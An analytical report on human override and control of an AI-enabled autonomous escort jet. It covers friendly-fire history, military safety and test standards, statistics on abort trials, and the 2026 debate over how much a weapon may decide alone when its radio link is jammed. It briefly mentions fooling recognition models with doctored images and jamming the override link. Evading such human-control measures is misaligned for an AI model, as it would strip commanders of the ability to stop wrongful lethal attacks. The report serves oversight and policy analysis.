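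The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues, by contrast, that moving from one pilot per vehicle to one pilot for many reduces mental load because it frees commanders to think about strategy. This may be true on a quiet patrol if the jets fly themselves. But the column offers no data, and Hawley's experience suggests that automation often gives people less to do from moment to moment but more to monitor. A program should set the limit on vehicles per pilot by testing pilots at the busiest moment of a mission, not by averaging their workload over the whole flight.

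The pilot needs some time to use any of the three remedies. The missile closing at 600 meters per second leaves too little time for them, so the commander has to decide in advance what the jet may do in response.

### People misidentify targets without AI

An override is worth having only if the person using it is right often enough. During an exercise in March 2001, a Navy F/A-18 pilot at a training range in Kuwait mistook an observation post for his target, even though no enemy was trying to deceive him, and dropped three 500-pound bombs. They killed five Americans and a New Zealander and injured 11 other people (Rhem, 2001, *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range*).

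In combat, the information people act on is often wrong. On 23 March 2003, soon after the Tornado's loss, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at An Nasiriyah in Iraq. Investigators blamed poor communications and a battle plan that changed during the fighting, among other factors, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). They found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had.

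Ray Ramos describes a similar failure on the ground in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

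The agreement among his sources misled Ramos much as the matching reports misled the people who shot down the F/A-18. He thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor data and pointing out contradictions. He still wants a person to decide whether to kill, because he believes AI can't replace human judgment in close combat. His mistake doesn't prove this, but it supports using AI to challenge a person's decision as well as to recommend targets.

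Ramos considers autonomous weapons more workable at high altitude, where he says the sky is structured and predictable. By that reasoning, autonomy would suit the escort jet. But the Tornado was at about 18,000 feet, on a published route home, when Patriot classified it as a missile. Even if airspace is simpler than a city street, a weapon may still misidentify an aircraft when many friendly aircraft are flying and one has a broken transponder.

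More recent cases involve both people and complex equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy's investigation found a rapid series of missteps, after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The strike group had entered the Red Sea seven days earlier and had just faced a volley of drones and cruise missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

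These cases rule out the idea that human control makes misidentification unlikely, but they don't show whether people or machines make more mistakes. Finding out would require counting correct decisions too, and comparing people and machines on the same targets under the same conditions. The kind of error also matters, because a bad rule or model can repeat the same mistake in every weapon that carries it, while a tired pilot makes one bad decision. A senior Royal Air Force source told FlightGlobal that Patriot's targeting was so generic that "many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria".

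## How can a program show that the override works?

An abort button that works on a test bench can fail in combat if the pilot notices an error too late, an enemy jams the radio, or a software update has slowed the jet's response. The escort jet's security authorization covers only part of this risk. The program also needs evidence from safety engineering, airworthiness checks, and tests with pilots, along with an argument that ties the evidence to a specific claim about the override.

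### Rating the hazard

The Department of Defense manages accident risk under its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882. The ratings below come from the 2012 text of Revision E. A catalog of standards lists the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current version, so a program should check the ratings against it.

Under *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers list each hazard, a condition that could lead to unintentional death, injury or damage. One hazard for the escort jet is that its model labels an airliner as a bomber while the missiles are ready to fire. The engineers then rate how severe the resulting accident would be and how likely it is. Any accident that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity categories.

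| Probability over one jet's life | Risk level if the accident is catastrophic |
|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional (likely to happen at least once) | High |
| Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious |
| Improbable (generally less than one in a million) | Medium |
| Eliminated (cannot happen) | None |

A catastrophic hazard never gets a "low" rating, no matter how good the override is. Training and warnings can make an accident less likely, but engineers are not allowed to claim that these measures eliminate the hazard.

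The standard also ranks the remedies. The best is to design the hazard out, followed by changing the design to make the accident less likely or less severe. Next come engineered devices that interrupt the chain of events, then warning devices, and finally procedures and training. An override that requires a pilot to watch a screen and press an abort button depends heavily on warning devices, procedures and training. A circuit that blocks missile release without the pilot's consent ranks higher because it is an engineered device. Engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for a hazard that could kill people.

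### Classifying the jet's weapon release

Engineers cannot estimate the failure rate of a new software function from past experience, as they might for a pump, so they instead rate software by the severity of the possible accident and how much control the software has. The control rating depends largely on whether a person or an independent safeguard can detect the hazard and intervene in time.

| Software control category | Example on the escort jet | Criticality if people could die |
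|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The jet fires by itself and nothing can stop it in time | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The jet fires by itself, but an independent safeguard has time to stop it | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | The pilot must complete the firing command, and independent backups cover each hazard | 2 |
| 4. Influential | The display lists air traffic expected that day, but the pilot need not act on it to prevent an accident | 3 |
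| 5. No safety impact | The software files a fuel record after landing | 5 |

The criticality number determines how much work the program must do. At a criticality of 1, engineers must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At 2, they may skip the code analysis.

If the jet fires unless the pilot objects, its weapon-release function is in category 1 or 2, depending on whether anything can stop the release in time. Either category leads to criticality 1. If the jet needs the pilot's consent to fire, the function could be in category 3, with criticality 2. But category 3 requires independent protection against each hazard, and a pilot who sees only the model's label can't check that label independently. Because the jet has both modes and would probably use the same release software for each, the program should treat the function as criticality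 1.

The cockpit display deserves the same treatment, because category 2 also covers software that displays a hazard to which an operator must respond immediately.

The safety standard's category names are easy to confuse with those in the weapons directive. A fire-and-forget missile that is semi-autonomous under the directive could have guidance software that the standard classifies as autonomous, because nobody can intervene after launch.

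Code analysis also reveals less about a neural network. The program that runs the recognition model may be short and easy to read, but its behavior depends on millions of numbers that no engineer wrote. The standard's definition of software includes data, so it should cover those numbers, but inspecting them won't show how the model will label an unfamiliar airliner. This is another reason to put the release checks in a small, conventional program that engineers can analyze.

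If the program leaves out work required at criticality 1, engineers must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the jet's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. This procedure leaves a record of who accepted the risk of an untested override, but it does not make the override safer.

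### Airworthiness

Airworthiness authorities in the military services examine whether an aircraft can take off, fly and land safely. They use a joint handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, whose criteria cover subjects such as structures, flight controls, software and weapons carriage.

For the escort jet, they would want evidence that a missile separates cleanly, that the jet remains stable when the pilot switches off target recognition, and that it flies predictably after losing its radio link. They might also ask whether breaking off an attack could overload the wings. Such evidence supports an override because aborting an attack should not make the jet crash, but an airworthy jet can still attack the wrong target.

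### Tests with pilots

Developmental tests help engineers find and fix faults, while operational tests check whether military crews can carry out their mission with the finished system. DoD Instruction 5000.89, *Test and Evaluation* (2020), calls for developmental tests in which actual operators run scenarios from beginning to end. For the jet, a test should therefore start when the model chooses a target and finish when the release circuit opens, with a squadron pilot making the decision.

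A separate instruction, 5000.98, now sets the policy for operational testing. The older one still matters for developmental testing, since DoW (2026) cited it in February as the authority for a new manual on cyber tests. GAO reports that, as of March 2026, the department planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year.

The most relevant operational test rules are in Manual 5000.101, which DoD (2024) wrote for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". They must also examine how quickly the system responds to the user's inputs and how well the user can predict what it will do, including when it goes beyond its expected limits.

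The manual requires a set of test data that developers never see. If the jet's developers trained the model on the same 10,000 pictures that testers later used, a high score might show only that the model had memorized them. The hidden set must include unfamiliar examples as well as typical ones. Testers must also try to deceive the model and corrupt its data, as an enemy would.

Engineers often compress an embedded AI model to fit on a small onboard computer, and compression can change its answers. DoD rules require testers to consider this effect, so results from the full-size model in a laboratory are not enough.

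The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods mature. It therefore suits a recognition model trained on labeled pictures, but would not cover a second model that learned to fly the jet by trial and error in a simulator.

Measuring the pilot's side of the override is harder. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing for calibrated trust, meaning that people trust a system about as much as it deserves. But DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. The guidebook also warns that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from users to designers, developers and testers. A program that measures only whether pilots press the button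 correctly would miss much of what designers control, such as how early the warning appears.

### An argument for one claim

Kapusta and colleagues propose a way to assemble such evidence. A program first states its claims and plans how to support them. It then tests the system, fixes problems and builds an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, until the relevant officials and users accept it. Once the system is in service, the program monitors it and reassesses the case.

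The method is meant to catch problems that fall between specialties. Security testers may look for ordinary software flaws while safety engineers check the machinery, and both may overlook what happens when a doctored image leads the AI to make a dangerous decision. An assurance case uses security and safety evidence together to support the same claim.

One claim for the escort jet might be "the operator can abort before weapon release". As worded, it is false whenever an enemy blocks the link. The program therefore has to narrow the claim to times when the link works and add that the jet holds fire when it doesn't. It also has to define the scope, for example one pilot with no more than two jets and four targets, over open sea, using a named version of the model. The case could then look like this:

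| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot sees the right target in time | Measured delay between the jet's choice and the picture, on a busy radio link | The tracking software swaps two aircraft, so the picture shows the wrong one |
| The pilot recognizes a wrong target and presses "abort" in time | Trials with squadron pilots at their busiest | The pilots in the trials knew that errors were coming |
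| The command reaches the jet | Flights under jamming, with forged and replayed commands | The enemy has a new kind of jammer |
| The jet obeys even if other software fails | Code analysis, and tests in which engineers freeze the mission computer | The abort circuit shares a power supply with the computer that failed |
| The jet holds fire when no command can arrive | Tests that cut the link at every stage of an attack | The jet mistakes a replayed signal for a working link |

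An override can be fast enough on average and still come too late in some cases. Suppose the jet warns the pilot 8 seconds before firing. The picture takes 1 second to arrive, the command takes 0.5 seconds to return, and the circuit needs 0.1 seconds to open, which leaves 6.4 seconds for the pilot. Pilots who need 4 seconds on average might still need more than 6.4 seconds one time in 20, and in those cases the abort would come too late.

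Small failure rates also add up across the subclaims. If each of the first four holds 99% of the time and failures are independent, all four hold about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). For all four to hold 99% of the time, each would have to hold about 99.75% of the time.

The framework does not set a passing score, prescribe test methods or say who must approve the case. This lets programs fit it to very different systems, but a lenient program could accept weak evidence and still produce a well-organized argument. The column on what would defeat each subclaim helps guard against this, particularly if someone outside the program fills it in. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs need more detail on the steps before they can apply the framework.

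### How many trials are enough?

Suppose testers run 300 independent abort trials and every one succeeds. This doesn't prove that the abort never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result by setting this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

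If an abort works in all 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because an abort that failed 1% of the time would still pass 300 trials in a row about 5% of the time.

| Independent trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. Testers who fix the fault can't delete that trial and keep the other 299, because those trials tested the old design.

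Testing alone can't support a claim that a fatal accident is "improbable". As the last row of the table shows, that would take three million flights with pilots, and no program will run that many. A program has to combine trials with analysis and with safeguards that don't depend on each other.

Some parts of the chain are quick to test. A bench rig that sends one abort command every ten seconds can complete 3,000 trials in under nine hours. Testing pilots takes much longer. They will start looking for mistakes if half the targets in a simulator are wrong, so errors must be rare enough to remain a surprise. If testers make one target in 20 wrong, they need 6,000 runs to get 300 abort trials. At 15 minutes per run, this takes 1,500 hours, or 50 hours for each of 30 pilots.

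Using only five pilots would save recruiting effort but weaken the result. Each pilot would do 60 of the 300 abort trials, and one pilot's trials tend to resemble each other. A common rough correction is:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials per pilot, and r measures how alike one pilot's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With r = 0.1, the 300 trials give only as much information as about 43 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to almost 7%. If each pilot always reacts the same way (r = 1), the program has only five independent results, and the bound is 45%.

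### Why old results lose their value

Test results apply only to the version that testers used. DoD notes that developers can train a model several times on the same data and get a different model each time. Even routine retraining could therefore make the jet confuse aircraft that it used to tell apart.

If the release circuit is separate from the model, tests of that circuit remain useful after the model is retrained. The pilot trials are more likely to become outdated, because a new model that takes two seconds longer to choose a target may leave the pilot two seconds less to stop it. A more accurate model can also weaken the override, because pilots who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

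An enemy can make test results outdated even if the jet doesn't change. Suppose the abort fails 0.5% of the time in normal conditions and 20% of the time against a new jammer. If testers used the jammer in 5% of trials, they would expect a failure rate of about 1.5%. If the enemy then uses it on half of all missions, the rate rises to about 10%. The upper bound assumes that future missions resemble the trials, but an enemy will try to create the conditions in which the jet performs worst.

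Repeating every test after every update would make updates very slow, which is dangerous if the update corrects a serious error. The assurance case can help the program decide what to repeat. For example, the program would need new link tests after a new jammer appears, and new tests of recognition, timing and pilots after the model changes. DoD requires program managers to set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs more operational testing. Testers must also support ways to detect changes in the incoming data and to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version helps only if the program has kept that version's test results and the enemy tactics that fooled the newer version don't also fool the earlier one.

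### A principle without a required document

The Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main process for buying software, lets programs develop and deliver software in short cycles. Daniel Lugo and James Davis of Purdue University studied the pathway and concluded that a program could follow it without writing a plan for human override.

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took a hypothetical program through the planning phase on paper. The program was for an AI that combines pictures, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary flight-planning software. At each stage they looked for guidance on five subjects and rated it as explicit, partial or absent.

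| Subject | Guidance for the targeting AI |
|---|---|
| Data and rights to use it | Partial |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit |
| Cybersecurity and tracing of versions | Partial |
| Monitoring and updates | Partial |
| Human oversight | Partial |

The researchers found many principles about accountability and the ability to disengage AI, but the pathway does not require an oversight plan or a review to check that an override exists. This matters little for the flight planner, because a person can check a route against the weather and fuel figures, but a targeting recommendation is much harder to verify. Lugo and Davis recommend a special track for AI programs, with oversight requirements written into the planning documents and reviews.

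The finding has limits. One author made all the ratings, so another expert might have rated some subjects differently. The researchers reviewed documents they collected in November 2025, which include neither the weapons directive nor the 2024 manual on operational testing of AI. A program that buys an autonomous weapon must satisfy both, and the senior review examines whether people can exercise judgment. The gap therefore matters most for decision-support software, which the directive probably doesn't cover.

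Testers can't easily check an override if nobody has written down who should be able to use it and how quickly. Requiring a plan would add paperwork, and a program could fill the plan with vague promises, but a short one with a time limit, a list of conditions and the name of the person responsible would be worth the effort.

### Pressure to approve weapons faster

Hegseth's counter-drone order of late September 2026 shows how the department is trying to speed up approvals. Vincent reported that the corrected version, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

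A good argument for this rule is that recording the risk of waiting corrects an imbalance in blame. An official who approves a faulty weapon may be blamed for an accident, while nobody may blame an official who leaves a base undefended for six months. But the rule could create the opposite imbalance, because a refusal based on failed abort tests goes into the same record as a delay caused by paperwork. The department could reduce this danger by recording the reason for each refusal, with the test results, alongside the risk of waiting.

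Officials under this pressure have two obvious ways to move faster. They can reuse an approval that another office has given, which makes sense for a radio or gun that hasn't changed. But an abort test on an empty desert range is weak evidence of how the abort will work at a base beside a civil airport. They can also grant interim permission while tests continue. This protects people sooner and provides experience from real use, but 30 successful abort trials are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. Interim permission is easier to defend if it has an expiry date and requires a person to approve every shot.

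Under the corrected version, military organizations send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal advisor instead of a deputy general counsel. Hegseth also removed a line saying that this deputy would help coordinate a "fielding review". The legal review remains, but it is less clear who coordinates the fielding review. This matters because a supervised weapon that defends a base against drones may be exempt from the senior review of autonomous weapons, in which case ordinary tests and legal checks would have to catch its faults.

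The department has also reduced independent oversight of testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that some of its work was redundant and not required by law, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The military services have their own operational test organizations, so the cut did not end operational testing.

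But the services that run those tests also want the weapons. The central office reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and can challenge a service that tests a weapon only under easy conditions. It has previously exposed cyber weaknesses in many weapons and found the Army's training standard for Patriot crews inadequate. Under the 2024 manual, its director also approves exceptions to the AI test rules for the programs the office oversees. With half its former staff, the office has less time to examine each request for an exception just as more AI weapons arrive.

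Some testing could be faster without weakening the evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommends adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a crash puts no crew at risk. With inert missiles and an empty range, the escort jet could fly many more abort trials than a crewed fighter could safely attempt. The rules would still have to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft, and the program would need enough pilots to make the trials independent.

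## How much autonomy is acceptable in the use of force?

US policy does not require a person to approve every attack, so testers and reviewers can pass a weapon whether or not it waits for approval. How much a weapon should decide by itself is a separate dispute, which reached military doctrine, Congress and the United Nations in 2026. People disagree most about what a weapon may do when nobody can contact it, such as whether the escort jet may attack a newly detected enemy fighter while the jet's radio link is jammed.

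### The case for wider autonomy

Some attacks leave no time for a person to respond. Against a missile closing at 600 meters per second, the escort jet has to launch its interceptor before the pilot can react. ARI, the advocacy group behind *Hands on the Trigger*, wants legal limits on autonomous attacks, but it accepts that whichever side observes and decides faster has an advantage. It also points out that the US has had autonomous weapons for decades. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system and its Phalanx gun can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot.

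The need for speed is a much stronger argument for autonomy in defense than in attack. A ten-second delay in responding to an incoming missile could result in the loss of a tanker. The same delay before an attack on a parked truck usually matters little, because the truck will probably still be there.

ARI considers jamming the best argument for autonomy. Until the link returns, a jammed drone can continue its mission only if it can act without its operator. But jamming also prevents the operator from catching a mistake, so ARI cites it as a reason not to let the drone attack by itself.

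The number of vehicles matters too. The Trump administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production in fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If one pilot supervises 20 drones and each sends a request for a decision every ten minutes, the pilot gets a request every 30 seconds on average. With 100 drones, the pilot gets one every six seconds, and in a battle many requests would arrive together. The military could train more pilots or let one approval cover several targets, as it already does when a pilot selects a whole flight of enemy fighters. Otherwise, each drone has to send requests less often.

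Supporters also argue that the US can't hold back while its rivals move ahead. Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, replies in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the same logic could be used against any restraint in war, since bans on chemical weapons also have disadvantages. A rival's faster missiles are a good reason to automate the tanker's defense, but a much weaker reason to let the jet choose its own targets on a ground attack.

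### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at. The Pentagon did not announce the change. Bloomberg obtained the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV ran Bloomberg's report in June.

A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a shift from current systems, in which a person starts each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

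Under today's practice, as the doctrine describes it, the escort jet would wait for the pilot to order an attack. Under the future arrangement, the jet would begin the attack itself, and the pilot would watch and could stop it. If the pilot were distracted or the radio were jammed, the jet would therefore not attack under the current arrangement but would go ahead under the future one.

The chapter is a forecast and does not authorize any weapon. An autonomous jet would still need the senior review under Directive 3000.09 unless it was exempt. The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. It says that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

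When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets".

The official's reply does not contradict the doctrine, because the reply concerns the present and the doctrine concerns the future. But the reply does not specify which decisions count as critical. It is also hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless "AI" means only systems that learn from data and excludes older weapons that follow programmed rules. An escort jet with a mode for hunting fighters would make the reply false. The department could adopt such a jet without violating the directive, which does not require a human in the loop.

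Military leaders were moving away from requiring a person in the loop before the Trump administration returned to office. DiNapoli recounts that in 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led North American air defense, told senators that the military had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop". In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Defense Department's chief AI officer, said he didn't think it was "possible anymore" to keep a person in the loop for every autonomous decision.

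The doctrine also expects AI to make targeting more accurate, for example by comparing data from several sensors. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check a proposed target against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children when it hit a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. Bloomberg did not attribute the strike to AI. A map check might catch such an error and would require no autonomy in the weapon.

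### Project Agincourt

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to plan the Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters for drone programs now scattered across the military. Owen West, who took leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

The command does not exist yet. To meet the October 2027 target for its first operational capability, the project's leaders set earlier deadlines in their November memorandum, according to Vincent: sending instructions to the forces by 4 December, discussing the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, and sending President Trump a nominee to lead it by 7 January 2027.

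It is unclear how much of this needs a new law. Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires authorization from Congress. According to the National Law Review, the President can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander. By that account, Congress may have to legislate only if the command is to have its own budget and buying powers. West and Strasiser wrote that without legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

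A small Pentagon office for uncrewed systems recommends where to spend money and is developing a way to buy drones with faster testing and fielding. The Army has ordered its own command for autonomous systems. It has also ordered faster work on several types of equipment, including combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", for use by fiscal year 2028. The term "autonomous fires" suggests weapons that can shoot, but it does not specify who would select their targets.

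None of these plans changes who must approve an attack. But the new command's mission is to build large numbers of affordable drones quickly and win "the cost exchange", meaning that a cheap drone should destroy something more expensive. An organization with this goal will be tempted to see a second radio or a slower approval step as added expense or delay. The command could also help by setting one standard for abort commands across all the services, which nobody does now.

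### The case for firmer limits

Much of the case for limits rests on the law of war, which requires someone to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. DiNapoli quotes Kathleen Lawand, then head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as saying that "decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans".

The commander can make this judgment before the jet takes off, which supports the case for autonomy as long as the facts behind the judgment stay the same. Suppose the commander accepts a small risk to ships below because the tanker is essential to the mission. Twenty minutes later, the tanker has turned for home and a crowded ferry has entered the area. The jet can measure the tanker's position, but it can't decide whether shooting down the fighter is still worth the risk to the ferry.

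Critics also worry that nobody will be held accountable for a wrongful attack. DiNapoli thinks responsibility can be traced. He imagines a commander who sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat. If the real target wore no hat, the fault lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone confuses blue with yellow, the fault may lie with the people who designed and tested it.

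In practice, the operator often takes the blame. After the collision of the USS John S. McCain, the Navy charged the ship's captain with homicide. DiNapoli cites reporting that nobody who developed or deployed the confusing navigation system faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the damage from a failure that others helped cause. An approval button could put the escort jet's pilot in that position. Good records of what the model detected, what the pilot saw and who set the limits would improve accountability more than the button would.

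AI can also fail when conditions change. According to ARI, the military's Maven system, which uses AI to find objects in images, was initially trained mainly on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the military tried to use it to monitor refugees, but it did not work well until developers added satellite pictures of Ukraine. A model may give no warning that what it is analyzing differs from its training data. The escort jet's AI could report 97% confidence in its identification of an aircraft even if its training pictures never included that type.

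Older weapons also made fatal mistakes, as Patriot did in 2003, but engineers could trace them to a programmed rule. ARI argues that people are needed because they can recognize tricks that fool a model. Researchers put tape on a stop sign and got a model to read it as a speed limit sign, but the tape would fool few drivers. A pilot has less of an advantage over a model when looking at a distant heat signature.

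Finally, a mistaken attack could start or widen a war. Suppose two governments agree to a ceasefire from 14:10, but the jet has permission to attack until 14:20 and the enemy is jamming its radio. At 14:15 it shoots down a fighter that is flying home. The model labeled the fighter correctly and the jet had permission to attack, yet the attack could end the ceasefire. The pilot of a crewed jet might also miss the news, but might wonder why the enemy had stopped fighting. This argument is based more on reasoning than on past cases, but a single case could do great harm.

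### Five seconds to decide

The following proposals would all limit autonomy, but they work differently when the link fails. Suppose the escort jet loses its link at 14:05. At 14:06 its model labels a new aircraft as an enemy fighter. The pilot has never seen this aircraft, which will be within firing range of the tanker in 40 seconds.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Operational commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must respond immediately.

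ARI based the number on research into how quickly people understand a situation. People can't form even a basic picture in less than about three seconds, and after about seven seconds extra time helps less. But one of the two studies it cites measured drivers in a laboratory test of automated cars. The pilot may have to interpret an unfamiliar radar track rather than a familiar road.

The five-second window ARI proposes may also be too short by its own account. ARI writes that an operator can't properly assess and override the machine when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. It says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, whereas FlightGlobal reported that the crew had less than a minute. If FlightGlobal's figure is closer, the crew made that mistake despite having a much longer window than ARI proposes.

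The law would also have to define what the five seconds cover. If four missiles approach the tanker at once and the pilot gets one five-second window for all of them, the pilot has 1.25 seconds per missile. If each missile needs its own window, the pilot gets 20 seconds, during which a missile flying at 300 meters per second travels 6 kilometers.

The wording matters even more when the jet's communications are jammed. If the law only requires a delay, the jet can legally wait five seconds, receive no answer and fire at the fighter, even though no person has had a chance to decide. If the law requires five seconds in which a person can stop the attack, the jet must hold its fire unless it has a waiver or counts as a defensive system. An escort exists to defend another aircraft, so its program office could try to claim the defensive exception for most of what the jet does.

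The proposal's main strength is that testers can measure it. It would also put the burden of proof on officials who want to remove a person from the decision. Congress should specify that the window counts only if the pilot has an image of the target and a working way to stop the attack.

### Meaningful human control

Many supporters of a treaty want "meaningful human control" over weapons, but governments have not agreed what this means. DiNapoli compares definitions from four organizations and finds that three of them, including the ICRC, require that a person be able to intervene. He rejects this requirement because it would exclude defensive weapons that many countries already use.

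His own test is whether a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators who take part in each decision, or as supervisors who oversee the system as a whole. If they do less in one role, they must do more in another. For instance, a supervisor might be unable to follow every drone in a swarm but could correct the swarm after some drones behaved wrongly.

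When the link is jammed, no operator or supervisor can reach the escort jet. Human control then depends on how well people designed the jet, tested it and planned the mission. DiNapoli's test could allow the jet to attack the new fighter if that earlier work was good enough. The ICRC doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects and attacks its targets.

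It is also unclear how much testing would replace a missing pilot. DiNapoli argues that people can understand a system from extensive tests even if they can't explain its inner workings. He compares this to Johannes Kepler, who described how planets move decades before Isaac Newton explained why. But the comparison doesn't account for an enemy, who can study the jet and deliberately create conditions that its testers never tried.

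The United States has repeatedly rejected meaningful human control as an international standard. DiNapoli thinks existing US rules on design, testing and oversight already amount to much the same thing, though they are disjointed. He also sees the term's vagueness as a strength, since courts have long used flexible standards such as what a "reasonable person" would do. Courts can refine such a standard over many cases, but a program manager who has to decide, before the first case arises, whether a particular jet may fire gets little help from the phrase.

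### Different rules for different functions

Another approach is to grade autonomy by function and by phase of the mission, instead of calling the whole jet autonomous or not. The rules for the escort jet might look like this:

| Function | Link working | Link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Flying, avoiding collisions and dodging missiles | The jet acts by itself | The jet acts by itself |
| Tracking and labeling aircraft | The jet acts by itself and shows the pilot | The jet acts by itself and keeps a record |
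| Shooting down a missile heading for the tanker | The jet acts, and the pilot can stop it | The jet acts within preset limits |
| Attacking a fighter that the pilot has selected | The jet acts after the pilot's selection | The jet finishes the attack within 30 seconds or stops |
| Choosing a new fighter to attack | The pilot decides | Nobody may start the attack |

The phase of the mission could also limit when the jet can use its weapons. The weapons could stay locked on the way to the tanker and on the way home, even if the jet would be allowed to use them beside the tanker.

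Under these rules, the jammed jet may not attack the new fighter, but it can place itself between the fighter and the tanker and shoot down any missile the fighter launches. The jet keeps most of its value while jammed, but the tanker is in more danger than if the jet could attack first, because the jet might not stop every missile.

This approach also relies on the model's labels to determine which rule applies. The rules are loosest for missiles because missiles leave the least time to respond. In 2003 the Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile, so graded rules might have given that battery more freedom to fire when its classification was wrong. The jet should therefore confirm a missile by its speed and acceleration before using the missile rule.

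### Orders written into the software

A commander can also write authority into the jet's software as constraints. Before takeoff, the commander might set these:

- attack only inside a marked area and only between 14:00 and 14:20;
- attack only two types of enemy fighter, and only if they are approaching the tanker;
- after losing the link, attack no fighters later than three minutes from the moment of loss.

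The mission computer would block any attack outside these limits. The file would go beyond the directive's rule on time and area by also recording who gave the authority and when it ends. Investigators could then see whether a wrongful attack followed or violated the commander's orders.

In the example, the jet lost its link at 14:05 and detected the fighter at 14:06. It may attack if its missile would hit before 14:08. The jet can therefore protect the tanker for a few minutes without the pilot, but an enemy can't extend this authority by jamming the radio for longer. The authority also ends before the ceasefire at 14:10.

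Constraints work only if the commander foresees what could go wrong. If the ceasefire had begun at 14:06, the jet would have broken it. Constraints also can't correct a wrong label if the airliner is inside the area and appears to be approaching the tanker. Because a commander can loosen a limit by editing a file, a tired officer might change a three-minute limit to 30 minutes without much thought. A program could require a second person to approve any change that loosens a limit.

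### Which rule should apply to the jammed jet?

The proposals lead to different answers for the same fighter:

| Proposal | May the jammed jet attack the new fighter? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Five-second minimum | Unclear | Whether the law counts a delay that nobody can use |
| DiNapoli's meaningful human control | Possibly | How well people designed and tested the jet and planned the mission |
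| Rules by function and phase | No, but it may shoot down the fighter's missiles | Whether the model labels the threat correctly |
| Constraints in the software | Yes, if the missile hits before 14:08 | What the commander foresaw |

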